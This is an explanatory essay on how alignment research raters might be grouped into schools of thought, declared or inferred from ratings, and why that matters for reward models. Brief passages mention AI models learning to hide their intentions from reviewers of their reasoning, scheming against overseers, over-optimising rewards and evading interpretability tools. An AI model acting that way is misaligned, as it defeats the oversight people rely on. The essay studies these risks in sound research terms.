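# Finding schools of thought among alignment research raters: declared affiliation and groups inferred from ratings

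## Why it matters how expert raters are grouped

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as their builders and users intend, and how to check that they do. Much of it is experimental, such as training a small model to misbehave to see whether tests catch it, or searching a model's internal workings for signs of dishonesty. Some of it is theoretical, such as trying to predict how systems far more capable than today's would behave. Several AI developers now want AI systems to do a growing share of this work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes part of the worry behind this in *Automated Alignment Researchers*: if models come to write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to read, it could become very difficult to tell whether they are acting as intended.

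Developers training an AI system need a way to tell good work from bad. In alignment research, they often ask experts, called raters, to score research outputs, and use those scores to train or select the system. Raters disagree, and some of their disagreement probably follows schools of thought, meaning sets of researchers who judge research alike for shared reasons. If the developers combine all the scores into one number, the mix of schools on the panel helps determine what the system learns to produce. Whether anyone notices this influence depends on how the developers group the raters.

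### Research without an automatic test

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear success criteria on which experts reliably agree. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may reach different answers.

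Progress is easier to measure in research that aims to make AI more capable, because developers can train a model, run it on a benchmark, change the training and run it again. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model will take harmful actions that nobody wanted once it is deployed, and they can't safely find out by deploying a powerful system and watching. So they use proxies such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models with deliberately planted flaws, and measurements taken from inside the network. Someone then has to judge how much a proxy reveals about the powerful system, and no program can check that judgement.

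The problem affects only part of the field. When researchers have characterized a failure and built a benchmark for it, an AI system can try one method after another and keep whatever raises the score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) deals with failures of this kind. Its discussion of future work describes others that have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. On these, automated researchers "have nothing to hill-climb against". Choosing between two research proposals presents the same difficulty, because neither has results to measure yet.

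### From scores to a reward

Turning expert opinion into training takes a few steps. The system under training receives a task, say to plan an experiment, and writes several outputs. Raters read some of them and give scores. Training consumes far more scores than busy experts can supply, so the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what the raters would have said about any given output. From then on the reward model does the scoring, and its score is the reward. (In the older and still common version, raters compare outputs two at a time, and the reward model learns a scale from the comparisons.)

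Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, approximate what one step of training then does to the system:

Δπ(y | x) ≈ η · π(y | x) · A(x, y)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the system answers task x with output y, η is a small step size, and A is the advantage, which is the reward of y minus the average reward for attempts at the same task. Outputs with above-average rewards become more likely, and those with below-average rewards become less likely. Adding two points to every score does not affect the update, because the average rises by two points as well. The system therefore learns which outputs the panel prefers and by how much, so raters who disagree about which of two outputs is better also disagree about how training should change the system.

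The reward model only approximates the raters' judgement, and hard training exposes its flaws. At first, the raters' opinion of the outputs rises with the reward. Later, the reward keeps rising while the raters' opinion falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. Ye and Benton propose stopping at about the point where this begins, collecting new expert feedback on the system's current outputs, updating the reward model and then resuming training.

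They tried this on alignment research with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The model read a research proposal and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. The proposals, about 300 for training and 60 for testing, came from two training programmes for safety researchers, MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program. The expert wrote a detailed report on each plan it graded, then scored the plan from 0 to 100, where 50 stood for the work of a median alignment researcher.

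The expert was Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model standing in for a human expert, which let Ye and Benton test how much unlimited expert attention would help. Training Haiku directly on the expert's scores for roughly 100,000 plans raised the average score by 18 points. They took this gain as the ceiling and tested how much of it they could recover with less expert feedback. When Haiku 4.5 graded the plans using the instructions written for the expert, training recovered 39% of the gain before over-optimisation set in. Giving the grader rubrics distilled from the expert's feedback did no better, at about 35%. Fine-tuning the reward model on the expert's full written reports recovered the whole gain with a tenth of the expert samples.

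A tenth is a large saving, but it still leaves thousands of plans to grade. The lighter of the two fine-tuning schedules began with 3,000 and added 1,500 at every update. The 18 points are also based on Claude Opus 4.5's grades, over only one or two training runs per method. For the grouping of raters, the most important feature of the set-up is that Ye and Benton used a single expert. Its grades may vary from one reading to the next, but it belongs to no faction and there is no second expert to disagree with it. A laboratory that replaced it with people would need a fair number of them to grade thousands of plans, and would then have to decide what to do when they disagreed.

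### How far experts agree

The best available evidence on that comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), an Anthropic benchmark that tests whether AI models can tell which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Its headline chart labels 77% as expert human performance and shows the best model, Claude Fable 5, at 60%. The benchmark's answer key consists of opinions, since none of the proposals came with a result that could settle which was better. The 77% therefore doesn't measure how often experts pick the better proposal.

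Baig and colleagues collected the opinions from ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field, recruited through MATS and Constellation, a research centre. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 prompts. Four researchers scored each set of three from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. They then discussed their differences in pairs and revised their scores.

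Baig and colleagues built the answer key from pairs of proposals that one researcher, after discussion, scored at least two points apart while reporting strong confidence about both. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. They capped how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. The 77% figure is how often other researchers, who had not discussed the proposals with the first, preferred the same proposal. It covers 85 pairs because the rest produced only ties. In most pairs the two proposals answered different prompts, and often none of these other researchers had scored both, so the comparison draws each proposal's score separately from those who had rated it. Baig and colleagues think this makes agreement look slightly lower than it is.

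The selection has a much larger effect in the opposite direction. Before any discussion or filtering, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Discussion alone did not help, since agreement afterwards was 49% across all levels of confidence. Agreement was clearly better than chance only for judgements that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion, where it was 68% across 58 comparisons. Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 answers in the key (38 and 27), and four supplied none. On 16 pairs, most of the outsiders preferred the proposal that the key counts as worse.

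Some of this disagreement may be due to haste. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The schedule partly supports this doubt, since judges had 90 minutes for five prompts, or six minutes per proposal, before the discussions began. If haste were the only cause, the disagreement would be mostly noise, and a larger panel would fix it.

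The recorded discussions suggest that researchers disagree more often because they have different expectations or priorities than because of mistakes that colleagues can correct. Baig and colleagues had a language model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17%, somebody had misread the proposal, and in 9%, somebody did not know of relevant earlier work. The two largest categories were different expectations about the facts (23%), such as how well a technique would carry over to new settings or how future AI systems would behave, and different weightings of importance, tractability and novelty (21%). One pair, for example, understood each other but kept their rankings of a simple study that one researcher valued as a foundation for later work and the other found unoriginal.

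Schools of thought would be expected to produce differences like these, because a person's expectations about future AI do not change from one proposal to the next. But the evidence does not show that they did, because the analysis sorts disagreements by cause and not by person, so we cannot tell whether the same researchers repeatedly took the same side. All ten researchers also worked in closely related areas and were judging empirical projects. A panel that included theorists might well split more sharply.

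### Approval and correctness

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that even if raters agreed, their agreement would be poor evidence that a piece of alignment research is correct. They are concerned with fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so that people err in the same direction rather than at random. Their example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists supposed light to travel through. Most physicists accepted it on little evidence until experiment and then relativity theory forced them to abandon it.

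Physics recovered because later work exposed the mistake. Alignment research may not have time to recover, since an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. A system trained on human approval also learns to produce whatever people approve of, so the errors left in its work will tend to be the ones people miss. Adding more reviewers does not necessarily help, because reviewers share biases.

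Bowkis and colleagues argue this rather than measure it, and they concede that many errors in current AI research output are still fairly easy to catch. The strength of their argument depends largely on how much of alignment research consists of tasks where experts are systematically wrong rather than unsure. Models have learned to write well from human feedback, for instance, though Bowkis and colleagues would answer that writing is a fuzzy task people can judge reliably. Even a weaker form of the argument matters for panels of raters. Six raters from one school share assumptions, so if one of them overlooks an error, the other five probably will too, and their six votes provide less evidence than six independent ones. Sorting raters into schools can reveal this dependence, but not which school is right.

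### What an average hides

The obvious way to combine a panel's scores is to average them. Whether that is sensible depends on why the scores differ. Suppose the score that rater i, who belongs to school g, gives to output y has three parts:

score = q(y) + s_g(y) + e_i(y)

The first part, q, is the quality that every rater recognises. The second, s, is what the rater's school adds or subtracts. The third, e, is the rater's individual error, such as a misreading or a lapse in concentration. As the panel grows, the individual errors cancel out, but the school effects do not. Their average is each school's effect multiplied by its share of the panel, summed over schools, and it does not change if the panel doubles with the same mix. The shares therefore act as weights on rival views of what good research is, and they may reflect only who had time to take part.

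Averaging also hides disagreement between raters. Four scores of 5 average to 5, and so do two 9s and two 1s. A reward model trained on averages therefore receives the same number for an output that every rater finds middling and for one that half the panel admires and the other half thinks worthless.

Raters can be grouped in two broad ways. Declared affiliation is a label available without looking at the ratings, such as a rater's employer or self-description. Inferred groups are those a statistical method finds from patterns in the ratings alone. The two methods can group the same people very differently. In an invented example, eight raters, four from each of two employers, score three research outputs from 1 to 10. Six of the raters are experiment-minded and two are theory-minded.

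| Rater | Employer | Leaning | Output A | Output B | Output C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | experiment | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | X | experiment | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | X | experiment | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | X | theory | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| 5 | Y | experiment | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| 6 | Y | experiment | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| 7 | Y | experiment | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| 8 | Y | theory | 2 | 9 | 6 |

Sorting this panel by employer gives two groups of four with identical sets of scores, so an analyst could reasonably report that the two organisations agree. But the scores themselves divide the panel into a group of six and a group of two, which rank A and B in opposite order. The "leaning" column would identify these groups directly, but a real laboratory has that column only if it asks its raters and they describe themselves accurately. Real scores are never this tidy, so finding such groups takes a statistical model.

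## What counts as a school of thought

A clustering program will divide almost any table of ratings into groups, so an analyst must first decide what the groups should represent. People use "school of thought" for researchers who reach the same verdicts, who apply the same standards, whose opinions on different questions are related in the same way, or who work together. These traits often coincide, but two raters can share any one of them and differ on another.

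### Four meanings of "school"

Ada and Ben, two invented raters, read a proposal to plant a hidden flaw in a small model and test whether auditors can find it. Both score it 8 out of 10. Ada likes the cheap experiment and the clean comparison with an unflawed model. Ben values it because he worries about future AI systems that conceal their aims. If the proposal kept its design but replaced the hidden flaw with an ordinary programming bug, Ada would still give it 8 and Ben might give it 3. They reached the same conclusion using different criteria, so their agreement here is a poor guide to how they will score the next proposal.

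Carla and Dev both value an experiment on a small model only for what it reveals about much larger ones. Carla expects the auditors' methods to work on larger models and scores the proposal 8, while Dev expects them to fail there and scores it 3. They share a criterion, though from their scores alone they look like members of rival schools. A successful test on a larger model should change Dev's mind, but it would give Ada and Ben no reason to agree about programming bugs.

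Grouping raters by their criteria requires data on those criteria, which scores alone don't supply. *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025) provides an example of such data from people who were not alignment raters. They judged how conscious a language model seemed, and grouping them by how much each feature of the model influenced their judgement produced seven clusters. A developer could try something similar with the reasons that raters write next to their scores.

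Eva and Finn connect their beliefs in the same way. Both think the value of theoretical work depends on how soon very powerful AI will arrive, because theory takes years to produce useful results. Eva expects such AI within three years, so she marks proposals on how soon they will yield results, while Finn expects it in thirty and marks them on depth. Their criteria and scores differ, but anyone who knows their forecasts could predict both.

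Sociologists have methods for finding people like this. In *Mapping Economists' Belief Spaces Using Survey Data*, Van Gunten used correlational class analysis, which correlates respondents with one another and groups those whose answers follow similar patterns, even if the answers themselves differ. In a 2011 survey of American economists, it put people from both ideological extremes into the same class. *Finding patterns of meaning* (2024), a paper on such methods, cites a contrast between "who agrees on what the argument is about" and "who agrees on the substance of issues". A developer who used this method on alignment raters might therefore put Eva and Finn in one group, even though they would reward opposite proposals.

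Hana and Ivo trained under the same supervisor and write papers together, so they belong to one social community. But Hana wants experiments and Ivo wants proofs, and they routinely score the same proposal six points apart. *Consensus, Polarization, and Alignment in the Economics Profession* (Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy, 2016) points out that words such as "school", "camp" and "faction" imply stable patterns of interaction and identification as well as similar opinions. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) looks for social communities by mapping coauthorship among 4,564 authors with more than one paper. Coauthorship is better evidence that people collaborate than that they would score a proposal alike, since people may choose coauthors for skills they lack.

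For training an AI system, it is useful to count two raters as members of the same school if, after allowing for the quality that everyone recognises, they lean the same way across many outputs because they apply the same criteria. Scores can show that raters lean the same way, but not that they share criteria. The criteria matter because a system under training may produce work unlike anything the raters have seen, and raters who share criteria are more likely to keep agreeing about such work. Shared connections or a shared community may explain how a school formed, but neither is enough to make raters a school.

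### What rival schools may disagree about

Researchers disagree about what AI alignment is. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three ideals. Under Task Reliability, a system is aligned if it does what people want it to do, so a model that invents fewer facts is better aligned. Under Social Judiciousness, a system is misaligned if its outputs, in the settings where people use it, create or worsen harmful social trends such as discrimination. Takeover Avoidance is about future systems that might pursue their own aims and escape human control.

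These ideals can lead raters to disagree about the same piece of work. Suppose a proposal would make a model less likely to invent facts. A rater who cares about misinformation has reason to score it highly. A rater who worries about takeover may object that it makes the model more competent, which could make it better at scheming against its overseers. Jha and colleagues give another example, in which developers train a model until its written reasoning no longer looks objectionable. The outputs improve by the developers' measure, but the model may have learned to hide its intentions.

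Raters may also disagree about what counts as evidence. Work on takeover has to reason about systems that nobody has built, and critics dismiss it as speculation. Jha and colleagues consider this a difference of degree, since predicting how a deployed system will affect society takes speculation too. AI safety researchers have a related disagreement among themselves. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) quotes the researcher Steinhardt, who distinguishes an engineering approach from a philosophy approach. Engineers start from problems in present systems, while philosophers reason about very advanced systems and accept thought experiments that would be implausible for today's.

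It is unclear whether such disagreements concern facts or values. Jha and colleagues argue that they cannot be purely about values, because almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who put other ideals first must find a takeover implausible. This doesn't quite follow, because someone might think a takeover possible and still judge present harms more urgent, or believe that nobody yet knows how to do useful work on the problem. Both kinds of disagreement appeared in the discussions that Baig and colleagues recorded.

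The three ideals describe positions, and nobody has shown that raters sort themselves into three matching groups. Jha and colleagues argue conceptually, without survey data of their own, and do not claim their list is complete. They accept that some projects, such as filtering training data, can serve several ideals at once. The paper followed an informal essay, *The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'* (Grietzer and Jha, 2024), whose categories one of its authors described as "very rough attempts at demarcating research tastes".

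Jha and colleagues recommend that major conferences give each area of alignment its own pool of reviewers. If a developer did the same with raters, people with more relevant knowledge would judge each output. But raters who reject an ideal would seldom see work based on it, so their objections would drop out of the training signal.

### Severity, expertise and random error

Raters can also differ for reasons unrelated to their school of thought. One is severity, a rater's tendency to score everything low or high. Suppose three raters score the same three papers.

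| Rater | Paper 1 | Paper 2 | Paper 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Kim | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Lena | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Jonas and Kim rank the papers in the same order, with the same gaps between scores, but their raw scores are 3 points apart on every paper. Jonas and Lena's scores differ by only 2 points on average, even though they rank the papers in opposite orders. Grouping raters by how close their raw scores are would therefore pair Jonas with Lena. Subtracting each rater's average from their scores corrects this, giving +2, 0, −2 for both Jonas and Kim and −1, 0, +1 for Lena.

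In the formula for a rater's score, severity is one more term:

score = q(y) + s_g(y) + c_i + e_i(y)

Here c_i is a constant for rater i. It does little harm when every rater scores every output, because it shifts all the outputs' scores by the same amount. But when raters score different outputs, as busy experts usually will, an output can score three points lower just because Kim read it instead of Jonas.

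Subtracting averages can also erase a real disagreement. If all three papers were theoretical and Kim belonged to a school that thinks little of theory, her low average would come from that school's view. But it would look the same as general severity unless she also scored some experimental papers. Statistical models that estimate severity have the same limit.

Expertise is harder to separate from school of thought, because people tend to read about what already concerns them. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and asked how well they knew several concepts from safety research, including scalable oversight (methods for keeping control of AI systems as they become more capable than people). Among experts who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that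 some scepticism about AI risk comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

The opposite explanation fits the figures equally well, since people who already worry about AI may be the ones who study safety. Field also had some participants read a short warning about advanced technology and others a short news article that avoided existential risk. Opinions moved only slightly in any condition. A short passage is a weak test of how knowledge affects opinion, but the result gives little support to the idea that information alone would close the gap.

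Raters with the same specialism need not belong to the same school either. Van Gunten and colleagues found that, on one panel of elite economists, people with overlapping expertise were further apart in ideology, although they attribute this to how the organisers chose the panel. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) asked 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics whether their main area was technical, sociotechnical, governance or normative. The answer helps a developer find someone who can follow a technical paper, but two technical researchers may still score that paper very differently.

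Unlike random error, a school effect repeats from one paper to the next, but it takes many papers to tell the two apart. Three papers can be ranked in only six orders, so two raters who ranked them at random would match perfectly one time in six. Ten such raters form 45 pairs, of which seven or eight would match by chance on average.

### Consensus, alignment of beliefs and polarization

Three terms that Van Gunten and colleagues use for economists' opinions on policy can describe a whole panel of raters instead of pairs. Consensus is low variance on each belief, so that most people give about the same answer. Alignment of beliefs, which they also call tightness, is correlation across beliefs, so that someone's answer to one question helps to predict their answer to another. This sense of alignment is unrelated to AI alignment. Polarization, in its most common sense, means that answers cluster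 around two distant positions with none in between.

Each can occur without the other two. In the invented panels below, four raters state how much they agree with two claims, on a scale from 1 to 9. Claim A is that experiments on small models are informative about large ones. Claim B is that theoretical work should wait until someone can test it. Both columns list the raters in the same order.

| Panel | Claim A | Claim B | Variance on each claim | Correlation between claims |
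|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus only | 7, 8, 8, 9 | 8, 7, 9, 8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Alignment of beliefs only | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Polarization only | 1, 1, 9, 9 | 1, 9, 1, 9 | 16 | 0 |
| Polarization with alignment of beliefs | 1, 1, 9, 9 | 1, 1, 9, 9 | 16 | 1 |

In the consensus panel, the raters accept both claims, and their small differences on one are unrelated to their differences on the other. In the panel with alignment of beliefs only, a rater's answer on one claim perfectly predicts the answer on the other, but the answers spread evenly from rejection to acceptance, so there is no natural place to divide the raters into schools. In the panel with polarization only, the raters split in half on each claim, but all four combinations of answers occur, and knowing a rater's side on small models doesn't help predict that rater's side on theory.

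The bottom row shows what people usually mean by two rival schools. Van Gunten and colleagues note that the correlation in a panel like this comes from the split between the two camps and disappears within each camp.

Consensus can coexist with alignment of beliefs. If the four raters answered 7, 8, 8, 9 to both claims, the variance would be 0.5 and the correlation 1. A developer might then see broad agreement and miss that the remaining differences follow a pattern. Van Gunten and colleagues use "consensus + noise" for the hypothesis that people differ only at random around a shared opinion. More correlation than chance would produce is evidence against this hypothesis, but it doesn't show that people form separate groups.

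Consensus is also hard to measure in a single panel because it depends on the questions. The economists' survey, for example, included many questions with textbook answers. If a developer gave raters plainly bad proposals, it would find strong consensus but learn little about how the raters would judge difficult ones.

### Groups of people and groups of beliefs

Correlated beliefs can suggest groups of people that nobody has identified. Field reports that AI experts cluster into two viewpoints, one that treats AI as a controllable tool and one that treats it as an uncontrollable agent. The network behind this finding links statements rather than experts. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, and Field linked two statements when their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant (p < 0.05).

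The "tool" beliefs are that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, and that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves. The "agent" beliefs are that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field describes groups that hold these views but does not assign individual participants to them.

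Correlations near that threshold leave room for many people who fit neither viewpoint. If half the participants accepted each of three yes-or-no statements, and every pair of statements had a correlation of exactly 0.25, only 62.5% of participants would give the same answer to both statements in any given pair. About 44% would give the same answer to all three, compared with 25% if the answers were unrelated.

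Field's actual correlations may be higher, but the survey's totals also suggest that many respondents mixed beliefs from the two viewpoints. Before the reading passage, 43% agreed with the "tool" belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, and 77% agreed with the "agent" belief that researchers should be concerned about them. These figures add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both beliefs.

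A panel of alignment raters would not necessarily split along this line either. Safety researchers made up only about 9% of the sample, and most came from one fellowship programme. On a five-point agreement scale, they averaged 1.57 for the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks, compared with 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. A panel of similar researchers might sit almost entirely at one end of Field's divide and disagree about other things.

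By contrast, *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) sorts people. It applies a latent-class model, in which each person belongs to one unobserved class, to 5,255 survey respondents. The largest of its four classes, "Concerned Pragmatists", contains about 43% of them, and "Extreme Alarm" contains another 29%. These respondents are not alignment raters either, but a developer would need this kind of result. It gives the share of people in each class, which a network of statements does not.

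Documents can form clusters too. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) mapped the field as it stood four years ago. They used a language model to turn the titles and abstracts of about 3,200 articles into lists of numbers, which are closer together for articles with similar content. The k-means algorithm then divided the articles into five clusters, which they labelled agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment. They acknowledge that the choice of five was partly subjective, and that articles in the same cluster need not share a method or a research agenda.

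Authors also wrote in more than one cluster. Stuart Armstrong was among the five most prolific authors in four of them, with 154 articles in alignment foundations, 54 in value alignment, 22 in agent alignment and 9 in AI governance. An analyst who treated the clusters as schools and assigned Armstrong to alignment foundations would ignore more than a third of these articles. The map also does not show how an author would score other people's work, even if that author wrote in only one cluster.

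## Grouping raters by employer or self-description

A developer can group raters before they score anything. The simplest label is a rater's employer. Raters can also describe their own school, for instance by ticking "mostly theoretical" on a form, or an observer who knows the field can assign them to one. The observer's label still counts as declared affiliation, even though the rater declares nothing, because the observer doesn't need to see any scores.

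### Labels from an observer

Richard Ngo, a researcher formerly at OpenAI, wrote an informal, undated list called *Five clusters of alignment researchers*, which seems to come from about 2023. Ngo sorted researchers by how they think about AI risk and named thirteen people as central members.

| Cluster | View of the risk | Kind of work | Central members |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Catastrophe is very likely | Very different from mainstream machine learning | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares |
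| Structural risk | Catastrophe is more likely than not, through systemic risks and interactions among many AI systems | Fairly close to mainstream machine learning, but unusually speculative | Dan Hendrycks, David Krueger, Andrew Critch |
| Constellation | More optimistic than the MIRI and structural risk clusters; worried about AI that seeks power | More speculative or conceptual than mainstream machine learning | Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris, Holden Karnofsky |
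| Prosaic | Very capable AI will arrive soon | Experimental, and typically sceptical of theoretical arguments | Dario Amodei, Jan Leike, Ilya Sutskever |
| Mainstream | Misuse is usually a bigger worry than misalignment | Closest to mainstream machine learning, and less tied to specific threats | Scott Aaronson, David Bau |

MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the Constellation cluster is named after the research centre. Ngo calls any such division "very lossy" and asks readers not to overemphasise the differences. His gut feeling was that the clusters were roughly the same size.

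Many possible raters fall outside the list. Researchers who study how AI will affect animals, or how it might cause suffering on an astronomical scale, have no cluster. Neither do those who mainly want to prevent discrimination and similar social harms, unless the mainstream cluster's concern about misuse includes those harms. The clusters also combine beliefs about risk with research preferences, and some people will match a cluster on only one of these. A university theorist who thinks catastrophe unlikely shares the MIRI cluster's distance from mainstream machine learning but not its pessimism.

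Shoshannah Tekofsky also arrived at five clusters, but hers run from the most to the least optimistic: sceptics, humanists, empiricists, rationalists and fatalists. In *aog's Shortform*, the forum user aog described two especially influential clusters, mostly by organisation. One contains MIRI and groups that campaign to pause AI development. The other contains Anthropic, Constellation, Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates AI models. Ngo, by contrast, put Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, in the prosaic cluster and Redwood's Shlegeris in the Constellation cluster. A developer with one rater from Anthropic and one from Redwood might therefore count one school using aog's list and two using Ngo's.

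Even a single observer can group people inconsistently. In a comment about whether the right critics are invited to represent the field, Ngo used a different set of clusters, including Pause AI and academic machine learning, and placed Hendrycks in the academic one. He was answering a different question, so he hadn't necessarily changed his mind. A developer who used such labels would have to choose one list and record its purpose.

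### The case for declared labels

The argument for grouping raters by declared labels rests on four practical advantages, and each has a drawback.

Declared labels exist before any rating, so a developer can place a new rater in a group on the first day, whereas a statistical method needs scores first. A difference in scores between declared groups is also a real finding, because the groups weren't formed from those scores. Groups formed from a set of scores will differ on those same scores even if the scores are random.

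But nobody designed these labels to separate schools. An employer may hire people from several schools, and one school can spread across many employers. The *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, a survey of the field's research programmes, groups ARC Evals, Google DeepMind, Apollo and several academics under the single agenda of tracking what new models can do. It estimates that 13 full-time staff worked on this at ARC and about 50 elsewhere. Sorting by employer would split these people into half a dozen groups.

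Declared labels are also easy to collect. A question about employer takes a few seconds to answer, and a developer usually already knows whom it has hired to rate. Keeping the answers accurate takes more work, because people change jobs and organisations change their names. ARC Evals is now METR. Cameron Berg was at AE Studio when he helped run a survey of alignment researchers in 2024, and at Reciprocal Research when he answered someone else's survey in 2026. A developer that pools ratings from several years needs to know where each rater worked at the time of each rating.

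A third advantage is that people can check and dispute a declared label more easily than a group inferred from ratings. In 2026, CaML (Compassion Aligned Machine Learning) published the names and employers of 14 researchers on a survey panel. A reader pointed out that about half of them worked mainly on animals, digital sentience or extreme suffering, which is far from typical of alignment research. CaML agreed and offered to say so at the top of its write-up.

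Self-descriptions are harder to check, and a rater may choose one for influence. Suppose a developer gives two schools equal weight, and nine raters call themselves experimentalists while one calls herself a theorist. Each experimentalist then has one eighteenth of the total weight. If one of them switches to "theorist", the two theorists split half the weight, so the switcher's share rises to a quarter, 4.5 times as much as before. There is no evidence that alignment raters have done this. A developer could make switching less tempting by asking for self-descriptions before explaining how it will use them, though that works only once.

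Finally, a declared label stays the same when someone refits a model, whereas adding ten raters to a statistical analysis can change the groups that everyone else is assigned to. The drawback is that the label may also stay the same when the rater's opinions change. In 2026, Ngo wrote in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that his research had been moving towards much more foundational questions than he had expected. He had no employer at the time, so an employer label would not have shown this shift.

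All four advantages are about convenience and transparency. Only a comparison of the labels with actual ratings can show whether people with the same label judge research alike.

### What surveys of alignment researchers offer

The most promising data for such a comparison come from AE Studio, a for-profit company that also does alignment research. In early 2024 it recruited alignment researchers for its anonymous *Survey for alignment researchers*, almost entirely through posts on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular in the field. The survey took 10 to 15 minutes, and the company promised to donate $40 to a safety organisation for each researcher who completed it. About 125 researchers did, and *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reported the results.

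The form asked about background, personality and moral values, and then about alignment. Respondents rated how promising they found research directions, using categories from the *Shallow review*. They were most enthusiastic about evaluations of AI models and interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. They were next most enthusiastic about practical work on existing kinds of model, such as removing deception or making a model's goals more robust. Proposals to have AI systems solve alignment ranked lower, and theoretical approaches lowest.

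Respondents also predicted how the community as a whole would answer, and their predictions about research directions were very accurate. This makes the worry about self-descriptions more plausible, because raters who know which kinds of work are unpopular can probably guess which label would put them in a small group.

Some readers doubted that the sample represented the field. One commenter on the forum version expected it to consist largely of junior people who were less involved and often not fully employed in alignment. AE Studio replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. This partly answers the objection, but only about 40% had been involved for two years or more, and most were under 30. A laboratory's panel of senior experts would be rather different from this sample.

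Berg and colleagues tested whether several characteristics were related to respondents' opinions. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, predicted positions on alignment from personality and moral values significantly better than chance. Women were slightly less likely than men to see alignment as a matter of controlling AI. People who discounted future rewards more steeply were more favourable to theoretical work, but the correlation of 0.19 was weak, accounting for less than 4% of the variation in opinions about theory. Berg later mentioned a significant difference by geography too.

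AE Studio did not report a comparison by employer, and its write-up doesn't mention asking respondents which school of alignment research they belonged to. It has published the anonymised answers and its analysis code in a repository called *alignment survey dashboard*, so outsiders can run further tests. They can compare employers only if the anonymised answers include employers' names, which may have been removed because they could identify anyone who was the only respondent from their employer.

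The test would be difficult even with employers included. The write-up lists 25 organisations whose researchers took part and were willing to name them, but AI Safety Camp appears twice, once in full and once as "AISC", so there are 24. Some are laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Others are universities, training programmes, a working group and a shared research centre, and a person can belong to one of these while working for someone else. MIRI and Google DeepMind are not on the list. Even if all 125 respondents had each named one organisation, the average would be about five people per organisation.

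Groups of five can reveal only very large differences. Suppose five people from each of two organisations rate theoretical work on a five-point scale, and ratings within each organisation have a standard deviation of one point. The two averages would have to differ by about 1.5 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Combining organisations, say into companies, universities and training programmes, would give larger groups, but these would represent types of workplace, which are even less likely to match schools of thought.

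CaML's survey is more recent but much less useful for this purpose. In the first stage, the 14 panellists privately rated their agreement with 14 claims on an 11-point scale, which CaML reports as running from −5 to +5. In the second stage, the same questions and one more were posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, where anyone could answer them, and received 1,444 votes. CaML works to make AI systems compassionate towards all sentient beings, and chose questions that mattered to its own work.

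The panel and the forum voters differed most on the claim that work to prevent extreme suffering matters more at the margin than work to prevent existential catastrophe. The panel leaned towards agreement (+1.2 on average) and the forum voters towards disagreement (−1.2). The claim also divided the panel more than any other (standard deviation 3.2). CaML suggests that the split may reflect what the panellists work on, since some focus on suffering and others on catastrophe. This is close to claiming that declared affiliation predicts opinion, but CaML offers it as a guess and reports no test.

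The panel also disagreed about whether deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. Its answers averaged +0.4, with a standard deviation of 2.6, while 84% of forum voters agreed that such systems will be able to. This question is closer to an alignment rater's work, because a rater who expects the tools to fail has a reason to give lower scores to research that depends on them.

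Employer can't explain any of these differences, because no two panellists had the same employer. Twelve each came from a different organisation, including Amazon, Goodfire and New York University, and the other two were independent.

Nobody appears to have tested whether employer or self-described school predicts how alignment researchers rate research. Existing surveys can't fully settle the question because they cover research directions and general claims rather than individual papers. A researcher may find interpretability promising and still give a low score to a careless interpretability paper. Evidence from actual ratings has to come from other groups, such as data annotators.

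### Two raters who are hard to label

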